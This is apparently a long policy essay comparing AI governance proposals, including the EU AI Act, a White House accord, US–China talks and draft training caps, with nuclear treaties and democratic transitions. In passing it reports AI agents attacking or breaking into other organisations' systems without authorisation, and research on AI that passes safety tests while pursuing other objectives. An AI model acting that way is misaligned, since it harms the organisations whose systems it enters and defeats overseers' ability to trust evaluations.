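An early draft of the conference document stated that indefinite extension of the treaty did not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. The fourth revision left this out, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The treaty exempts five states because they had the bomb before 1967, which does not justify their having it. If members can no longer agree to say that the exemption is temporary, the five can more easily treat it as a right.

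Defenders of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can fairly point out that nine countries have nuclear weapons today, whereas President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 might have them by 1975. The world's stockpile has also fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to around 12,000. Alliances and the end of the Cold War explain part of both results, but the treaty probably helped limit the spread. It has done much less to get the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes to disarm.

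### Extra time under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a smaller, temporary exemption. The Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, to document each model and publish a summary of its training data, among other duties. For models put on the market before 2 August 2025, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu. For models released later, they had to comply from the start.

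In *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons calls the temporary exemption for existing models grandfathering and defends it as sensible because compliance takes a lot of time and effort. The advantage is also modest because it applies only to a particular model. A leading company gets no extra time for its next model, and leading companies replace their models every few months. The European Commission could not fine even the providers of newer models until August 2026. By the time the exemption ends, few people are likely to be using the models it covers.

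The same article of the Act is more generous to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A system already on the market at the relevant cut-off date is exempt from the rules until someone significantly changes its design. The exemption could last as long as the product does, unless the system is meant for use by a public authority, in which case the exemption ends in August 2030. The exemption also gives the owner a reason to leave an old system unchanged.

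### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president promoted the accord as a way of working with the companies instead of regulating them.

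The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor and an independent committee of each company's board are to oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency. The accord also does not name the auditors or specify what they must test. The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, so the leading companies will have a large say in what counts as good practice for everyone else.

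CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that officials met the companies again on 3 December and announced deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January. These dates make it easier to see whether a company has done what it promised, though a company that misses one faces no penalty beyond embarrassment.

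The companies keep their models, customers and freedom to decide how fast to develop new systems. A new federal task force is to hear from consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups and others, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Those groups can comment on a policy whose main terms the companies and the White House have already settled.

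### The US–China dialogue

Four days before the White House accord, the United States announced that it and China would hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, but the Chinese one refers to AI and the American one to super intelligence. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

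In a speech on 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he added that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences. Trump then met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and Bessent announced afterwards that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

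None of this limits what either country may build. Bessent said the military agreement would not affect the contest for AI supremacy, and that American companies had to keep their lead. On 16 November, days before the two presidents met, the US commerce department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

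The United States and China can discuss an incident channel on their own, but other countries have an interest in what they build. In July Xi warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices" and offered to help developing countries. At the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump said the United States would not allow any "globalist regulation" of the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi's warning also serves China's interests, since China is behind in advanced chips and would like other countries to adopt its openly available models.

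### Amodei's proposal to slow the pace

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers. In September 2026 he called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in July, when a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps:

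- every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

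The Anthropic co-founder estimated that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He said developers could gain this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". His plan keeps restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and adds measures against copying American models, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

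A limit on speed preserves the gap between competitors. If one company is a year ahead of another and a law restricts both to the same rate of improvement, the second company will still be a year behind when the law ends. With a ceiling on how capable any model may be, the follower could catch up, because the leader would have to stop at the ceiling. Amodei's plan could still narrow some gaps if evaluators delayed the most advanced models for longer than others, but he does not present that as its purpose.

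Critics focused on who was making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race between unregulated companies is dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questions whether the industry should police itself. Chinese criticism was harsher. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Alberto thinks a slowdown need not threaten the Western lead, because two American companies dominate and China is too far behind.

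The danger is real even if a leader has an interest in a slowdown, but that interest makes it important that someone else decides how fast is safe. Amodei partly accepted this in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI systems may take over their own development, and govern the pace of progress. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also argues that a safety-minded company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, which would make Anthropic's lead part of the safety plan, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

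### Letting others share in the gains

Two proposals deliberately leave present holdings in place and try to spread future gains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out one in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In his model, one or more private companies would develop AGI under government rules and stronger corporate governance, while individuals, funds and governments around the world could buy shares. The companies' owners would have some assurance that governments would not seize what they had built.

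Bostrom calls the model very imperfect but thinks it is more practical than a secret national programme like the Manhattan Project or an international laboratory like CERN. The model uses existing institutions, and incumbents would resist it less because they could keep their stakes. A foreign government that owned shares would also gain from the company's success, so it would have less reason to sabotage the company or start a rival programme.

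Anyone may buy shares, but only with money they already have. If a company's value rises a hundredfold, a worker who invested $100 has $10,000, and a founder whose stake was worth $10 billion has $1 trillion. The founder's stake is still 100 million times the size of the worker's. People with no savings get nothing unless someone buys shares for them. The wealthiest investors would also have the most votes, and the company's home government would keep its power to regulate the company.

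Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, expects advanced AI to increase the world's resources so much that powerful groups would do better to share the gains than to fight over them. An agreement could then leave nobody worse off and almost everyone far better off. Economists call a change that benefits someone and harms nobody a Pareto improvement, and Drexler calls the world he hopes for "Paretotopia".

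Suppose, for example, that two powers each hold 50 units of wealth, and each values every doubling of its wealth equally. If one tries to seize 90 of the 100 units and fails, it keeps only 10, so it should try only if its chance of success is above about 73 per cent. Now suppose that cooperation would increase the total to 10,000 units, or 5,000 each. A successful seizure would bring 9,000, while a failed one would prevent the growth and again leave the attacker with 10. The attacker should now try only if its chance of success is above about 91 per cent, because it has more to lose.

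The argument is strongest for things such as income, where each gain matters less the more people already have. It is weaker for military power, where a country may care mainly about being stronger than its rival. The argument also takes today's holdings as the baseline. If a company's wealth rises from 1,000 to 9,000 and a poor country's from 1 to 2, the condition that nobody be worse off is met, but it does not determine whether the poor country should have received more or take into account how either acquired its initial wealth.

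### Draft treaties to cap or halt training

Some proposals would restrict the leaders much more. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that considers advanced AI an extreme danger, published a draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop large training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

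The draft would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Owners of AI chip clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep them in registered facilities, where inspectors could check what they were used for. People could keep using current AI applications considered safe. The halt would last until developers could proceed without the dangers the draft is meant to prevent.

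This would end the race between the leaders but could preserve some of their advantage. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which is twenty times the proposed limit. If models above the limit stayed in service, their owners could keep selling access, while a country without one could not train its own on the same scale. The 1967 date in the NPT has a similar effect. But the leaders would give up far more than the nuclear powers did, because inspectors would monitor their chips too and the companies would lose the future systems that their investors are paying for.

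A 2023 open letter calling for an international AI treaty proposed a cap on the computing power used to train each new model. The cap would fall over time as better methods let developers achieve more with the same computing power, but it would not stop anyone from owning chips. The letter also called for a joint safety laboratory and shared access to safe models. Shared access would reduce the benefit of having trained a model before the cap, although the owner would still decide how to build and change it. *A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, proposes preventing superintelligence for at least 20 years and licensing large training runs and data centres, so companies would need continuing permission to use the chips they already have.

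### What each arrangement leaves in place

| Arrangement | Who keeps what | What they give in return | Who is absent from the talks | When the privilege ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Five states keep nuclear weapons | Promises to negotiate disarmament and share civilian technology | Countries still under colonial rule in 1968 | No date |
| EU AI Act | Providers keep older general-purpose models on sale under the old rules | Compliance later | People outside the EU, who had no vote on the Act | 2 August 2027 |
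| White House accord | Six companies keep their models and control of the pace | Internal controls, auditors and board review | Other developers and other governments | No date |
| US–China dialogue | Both states keep their models and chips; the US keeps its export controls | Incident warnings and human involvement in major military operations | Every other country | No date |
| Amodei's three steps | Leading companies keep their advantage, and the US its lead | Access for evaluators and limits on speed | China, until the third step | No date |
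| Bostrom's model | Present owners keep their stakes | The chance for others to invest | People with nothing to invest (no talks yet) | No date |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft | Users and owners keep current applications that are considered safe | A halt to larger training runs, and monitored chips | Most countries, if the US and China write the terms (no talks yet) | When development is considered safe |

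### Rules that burden the largest developers

Lawmakers can also place the heavier duty on incumbents. Illinois requires audits for AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires developers above the same threshold to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Start-ups do not have to pay for this work until they are large enough to afford it, which spares them a cost that might otherwise keep them out of the market.

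Revenue is an imperfect measure of danger, because a laboratory with rich investors and nothing to sell could train a very powerful model and remain below the threshold. An audit also does not take away a large company's models or market share. But these rules show that legislators do not have to exempt incumbents. Legislators also did not need the companies' agreement, because a state can regulate companies within its borders, but no comparable authority can regulate the United States and China.

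### Entrenchment or the only workable start

Defenders of modest agreements between the United States and China doubt that stronger ones are possible. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, explain why binding rules are close to impossible at present. The United States has no incentive to restrict its own industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to the inner workings of its models. A channel between the two governments for AI incidents avoids both objections, and they could build on it later if they came to trust each other.

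Countries further behind have not pressed for much more. Many developing countries depend on the United States or China for AI, and Wilkinson and colleagues find that they often put access to it ahead of making their own rules. Middle powers such as Britain also worry about losing access. Both groups may therefore accept an agreement that leaves the leaders in place if it lets them use the leaders' models, as in the similar bargain that promised civilian nuclear technology to countries without nuclear weapons. Because they would be accepting from a weak position, their acceptance would be poor evidence that they thought the terms fair.

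Wilkinson and colleagues expect that a serious accident could suddenly make stronger rules possible, and warn that others will impose rules on countries that are unprepared. They recommend drafting treaties in advance and giving public AI safety institutes the authority to act in an emergency. This preparation would give outsiders some influence over the terms. If outsiders wait, the governments and companies that already have the models and expertise will probably write the rules in a hurry.

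## How far the transitions are a precedent for AI agreements

Some writers on AI have drawn on South Africa's history. Prosus (2026), a technology investor, cites the negotiated transition and the constitution as reasons to think the country can govern AI well, but does not discuss what the negotiators conceded. Daily Maverick (2026) bases its warning on the later looting of state companies. Others use the general history of democracy. *Extreme power concentration*, an essay on how AI could gather power in a few hands, draws on the economists Acemoglu and Robinson, who describe democracy as a contract that emerged from bargaining with capitalists. Tech Policy Press' *When We Are No Longer Needed* argues that elites reluctantly widened the vote because they needed the public for economic growth, military strength and social peace. The comparison below is new and is based on the evidence from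 the three countries.

### What an AI incumbent can do if others refuse its terms

Pinochet's army could have overthrown an elected government, and De Klerk's could have gone on fighting. AI companies have no comparable force, but they can stay out of an agreement, move their work elsewhere or race ahead. These threats differ in strength.

A company must obey the law where it operates. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. A leading state can refuse to comply because no government stands above it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) describes the United States as publicly committed to winning an economic and technological race, while China has proposed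 a world AI organisation of its own.

If a leading state stays out of an AI agreement, the other states are in the same position as before the talks, whereas another coup would have left Chileans much worse off. But that position may already be dangerous. If a developer's training runs put other people at risk, its refusal to join an agreement prolongs a danger it created, and rewarding it for stopping resembles the bargain with a predator that Gauthier rejected.

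Companies can build abroad, but they still need chips, which weakens their threat to relocate. During President Trump's Gulf tour in May 2025, OpenAI and other American firms backed a massive data centre in the United Arab Emirates, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports. But *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a proposal by AI Futures Project forecasters for a joint US–China regime, says that only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. All of them are in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two. A developer might credibly threaten to leave California or Belgium, but it would find it much harder to get beyond the reach of the US government.

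Racing is the most serious of these threats. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, accepts that no country or company will risk its advantage by pausing for long while others continue. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when there are more than a certain number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Unlike a general, who could order his troops back to barracks once he had his amnesty, a developer that gets an exemption can promise only its own restraint. Concessions to one developer therefore achieve little unless its rivals are bound too.

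Incumbents also have a reason to emphasise the danger from rivals, much as reformers in the old regimes pointed to the hardliners behind them. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. It may be right, but it would gain from that policy, so governments need their own estimate of how close China is.

The generals' threat faded as they retired, so Pinochet's opponents benefited from waiting for him to grow old. The threat from an AI developer could grow instead, and people who wait for the developer to weaken may find that it has become harder to refuse. The Daily Maverick article cites researchers at Forethought, a research organisation, who identified conditions under which AI could help someone seize power: an AI workforce loyal to one leader, systems that pass safety tests while pursuing other objectives,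 and a monopoly of critical capabilities.

### Which way power moves

The old regimes kept much of their power and property, but they gave up control of the government. An AI agreement might reduce an incumbent's power, preserve it or increase it, and any of these could look like a modest concession to the existing distribution of power.

Suppose that one developer has 10 units of computing power and another has 1.

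| Rule | Leader after two years | Follower after two years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze both | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 |
| Freeze the follower and exempt the leader, which triples each year | 90 | 1 | 90 to 1 |
| Cap both at 10, while the follower triples each year | 10 | 9 | About 1.1 to 1 |

Freezing both the leader and the follower is like letting a landowner keep his thousand hectares. Exempting the leader from the freeze is like letting him buy more land while forbidding his neighbours to buy any, which none of the three settlements did. Under the cap, the leader keeps what it already has, and the follower reaches the cap about five weeks into the third year.

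Letting both triple would give the leader 90 units and the follower 9. The ratio would still be 10 to 1, but the gap would grow from 9 units to 81. Small differences in growth rates also compound. *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of an American economy growing by 150 per cent a year and a Chinese one growing by 100 per cent. If they start equal, the American economy is about nine times as large after ten years.

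A developer's strength depends only partly on computing power, since better methods can do more with the same chips. A cap also doesn't supply the follower with chips. If American export controls prevent a Chinese developer from buying them, it has no means of catching up even though the cap allows it to, and the leader keeps earning money from its 10 units.

Under Plan A, which resembles the cap, the United States and China would set a ceiling on the capabilities of AI models and raise it together. The forecasters think China would find this attractive because it is behind and the agreement would enforce a tie. The United States would have a reason to refuse, because it would lose its lead.

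Agreement may be easier if the two rivals are already close in capability. The Institute for Security Studies' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* puts the American lead at about seven months and argues that progress probably requires parity, as it did in nuclear diplomacy. Karl's account of pacts supports this, because the negotiators she describes settle only when they find they cannot win outright. A country that is ahead and still expects to win has less reason to bargain.

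### Past conduct, present holdings and future growth

An AI incumbent might ask for immunity for what it has done, security for what it owns or freedom to extend its lead. The evidence from the three countries is different for each of these demands.

Developers do have past conduct to answer for. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies. Sparing a developer a fine for such an incident is a far smaller concession than pardoning torture. Most of the argument against bargaining away punishment for grave crimes would therefore not apply, though the organisations whose systems the models entered would still have their own claims.

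Present holdings are closer to the property settlements. A company that bought its chips honestly has a better claim to them than a family has to land that soldiers seized from others. But owning chips does not settle whether a company may use them in ways that endanger others, just as owning a lorry does not settle how fast its owner may drive it. A limit on training is not expropriation, and a company cannot demand an exemption merely by proving that it owns the equipment.

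None of the political concessions closely resembles an AI lead that keeps growing. The amnesties covered a fixed period, and the number of appointed senators in Chile did not rise each year. Property is the closest case because it can also grow, and it proved the hardest concession to reverse. This precedent does not support exempting future growth in an AI agreement, and it is a reason to be more careful about such an exemption than the negotiators were about farms and shares.

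### Who negotiates and who can reopen the terms

The oppositions in Spain, Chile and South Africa left many people out of the talks, but their parties had large followings and soon had to stand for election. AI companies have no such mandate. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *A People-Centered Justice Approach to Implementing AI Governance* (2026) includes leading developers in AI governance as technical experts, standard setters and conveners. Governments need this expertise, but having it does not entitle developers to decide how much risk other people should bear.

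Most countries would have even less influence. Under Plan A, they would follow the joint rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth, but *Introducing Plan A* describes their status as not really voting. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* warns that institutions created only in Washington and allied forums would serve "the members of the club". It expects job losses to fall hardest on countries that export the services AI agents are learning to perform. Trade unions in those countries have as much at stake as software companies in San Francisco, but nobody has invited them to the talks between the two powers.

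AI developers' employees may be the closest equivalent to the unions in some transitions. In July 2026, more than 1,300 of them called on the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. Like the unions, skilled AI researchers might be able to strike over a broken promise while companies still need them, although employees who own shares also profit from their company's lead.

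The transitions also created institutions that could revise their terms. Chile's Congress eventually removed the appointed senators, and its judges found a way around the amnesty. A later legislature can likewise tighten a domestic AI law. The White House accord is weaker, since voters can change the companies' obligations only by electing people who will replace it with a law.

International agreements meet this condition least well. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies the Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, as the only binding international treaty on AI. The convention places no duty specifically on general-purpose models. If the United States and China negotiated a stronger agreement, no court or electorate could amend it if either country objected.

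Negotiators could include terms for cancelling an agreement. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) notes that courts already release people from contracts because of duress, mistake or gross unfairness, and suggests wider grounds for cancelling early agreements about AI wealth. The parties might, for example, let a future AI model decide whether a deal had been badly conceived. Outsiders would then have to trust the company that built the model, and that company could well be one of the parties.

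### Whether anyone can check compliance

Spaniards could see whether prisoners came home, and South Africans could see whether the polls opened. It was much harder to find out whether prosecutors had deliberately let cases lapse. AI agreements would likewise contain some promises that are easy to check, such as hiring an auditor, and others that are easier to break in secret.

Large concentrations of chips are fairly visible, because the biggest data centres are the size of small cities and use as much electricity as a power station produces. Plan A estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips and that a state using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Scattered machines are a poor substitute. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest decentralised training run so far reached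 only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model.

These estimates come from people who favour such a regime. They expect the monitoring technology to need another one or two years of development, and better methods will gradually let developers train dangerous models on less hardware. The Australian Institute of International Affairs page argues that a freeze asks each side to give up an advantage while trusting its rivals to do the same, and favours controlling the most dangerous uses instead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), outlines one possible path that starts with easier steps, such as a joint promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections.

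Arms control is a better guide to AI agreements than the transitions are. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a study of earlier security agreements, lists verification among the problems researchers still need to solve for AI. *AI Breakout Time* proposes to borrow from the Iran nuclear deal, which was meant to keep Iran far enough from a bomb that others would have time to respond if it broke the rules. The proposal attributes the deal's collapse to politics, not to the mechanism. An agreement may therefore collapse even if its signatories can verify compliance.

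### Why a flawed agreement may be worth signing

If the parties delay an agreement until the terms are fair, one side may by then be powerful enough not to need an agreement. Forethought imagines that the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources and have an equal chance of gaining a decisive advantage, which would leave the winner with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If each side values every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 100 units, which is two tenfold steps from either outcome. Sharing the resources would give each side 5,000 units, so both would prefer to share.

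An even division suits both sides while they are unsure who will win. Once one side's chance of winning rises above roughly 92 per cent, it does better by refusing an even division, and the weaker side has to accept less. South Africa's negotiators settled while neither side could defeat the other. If the ANC had held out for complete justice, it might have faced a stronger opponent later or been left with a ruined country. A government that is behind in AI faces a similar risk if it refuses every agreement that leaves the leaders ahead.

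The danger may also come before a fair agreement does. The Institute for Law & AI page argues that developers should slow down now, while their systems can break into companies but cannot yet disable a regional power grid. If a deal with a few rich companies prevented a disaster, people who own no shares in them would benefit too. A negotiator who insisted on redistributing the companies' wealth first would be risking those people's lives without their consent. Defenders of the transitions made the same charge against maximalists.

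Leaving incumbents in place might even reduce the danger. According to *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, dividing the industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so consolidation can help. This result supports having fewer competitors, but it does not show that the present leaders should remain or that they should keep all the profits.

### Why the precedent may not carry over

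The oppositions gave up a great deal because they were getting the vote. Mandela's party left farms with their owners in exchange for an election it expected to win, and from 1994 it could tax those owners and pass laws about their land. Without the elections, Chile's bargain would have left only Pinochet's constitution and his amnesty. Poor countries that accept an American or Chinese lead in AI in return for access to a chatbot gain no power over either government. The access may be useful, but the supplier can withdraw it.

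The bargaining power that produced democracy may be temporary. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) argues that modern democracies arose from an unusual set of conditions that may not last as automation advances. Strikes gave some opposition movements bargaining power, but a strike does a regime little harm if machines can do the strikers' work. People who accept a poor agreement now, hoping to improve it later, may have less to bargain with by then.

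Chile's democrats could leave some terms for later because the army was losing influence. That approach would not work against an opponent whose lead triples every year. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* objects more broadly to governance that only defends the status quo, and calls for large investments in public goods and democracy.

The argument from urgency is only a partial answer to this. Urgency is a good reason to sign quickly, but a freeze on both developers takes no longer to write than an exemption for one. If the leader would have accepted the freeze, the others gained nothing by granting the exemption. The others have to test this in negotiations, as the ANC tested De Klerk's demands for permanent power-sharing, because a leader will naturally describe its preferred terms as its minimum. If a leader truly refuses anything except an exemption, the transitions support granting it only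 if the others also gain some practical means of ending it.

### Terms supported by the country evidence

End dates have the best record, as South Africa's shared cabinet and Pinochet's army command showed. But Forethought warns that as an AI agreement nears expiry, each side may race for a stronger position, and the new terms will favour whoever has become more powerful. South Africa's arrangement suggests a partial answer, since the guarantee of cabinet seats expired but the constitution did not. An AI agreement could likewise end the incumbent's exemption on a set date while keeping the limits on training in force, so the incumbent would need others' agreement to extend the exemption.

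Immunity should depend on disclosure. A regulator could waive the fine for a developer that promptly and fully reported an incident, and impose the full penalty on one that hid it. South Africa offered amnesty in exchange for disclosure, but soldiers who did not expect a trial had little reason to confess. A developer that expects nobody to discover an incident likewise has little reason to report it, so the regulator needs inspectors and access to records.

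Valery (2026), in *Promoting Transitional Justice and Accountability in Africa*, recommends replacing blanket amnesties with conditional ones that exclude senior commanders. An AI law could similarly deny immunity to executives who ordered a cover-up. It could also omit South Africa's bar on civil claims, so that a hospital whose records were stolen by an AI agent could still sue.

The incumbents' promises should be enforced at least as strongly as their privileges. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) finds that one bargain in South Africa's settlement paired protection of private property with a commitment to transform the economy. An owner could go to court to defend a farm, but much of the promised transformation depended on budgets and political will. The prosecutions that were supposed to follow the amnesty also depended on officials, who did not pursue them. Valery proposes specialised prosecution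 units with constitutional protection and their own funding. For AI, this would mean auditors whom the companies cannot dismiss, and an exemption that lapses automatically when a developer fails to meet a safety duty. Agreements should also include small penalties. The order that shut down Anthropic's models in June cut off every customer, and officials will hesitate to use such a disruptive power over a late report.

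People who were absent from the talks should be able to start a review without the incumbents' permission. The Chilean families who kept filing complaints and the widows of the Cradock Four had no seat in the negotiations, yet they did more than most politicians to limit what the negotiators had conceded. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes a global consultation through the AI companies' own platforms. This could reach far more people than a treaty conference, since ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June, but the companies would be running the inquiry into their own position. Being consulted also wouldn't give people a right to a decision. The widows succeeded in 2008 because a judge could strike down the prosecution policy, whether or not the government wanted to hear from them.
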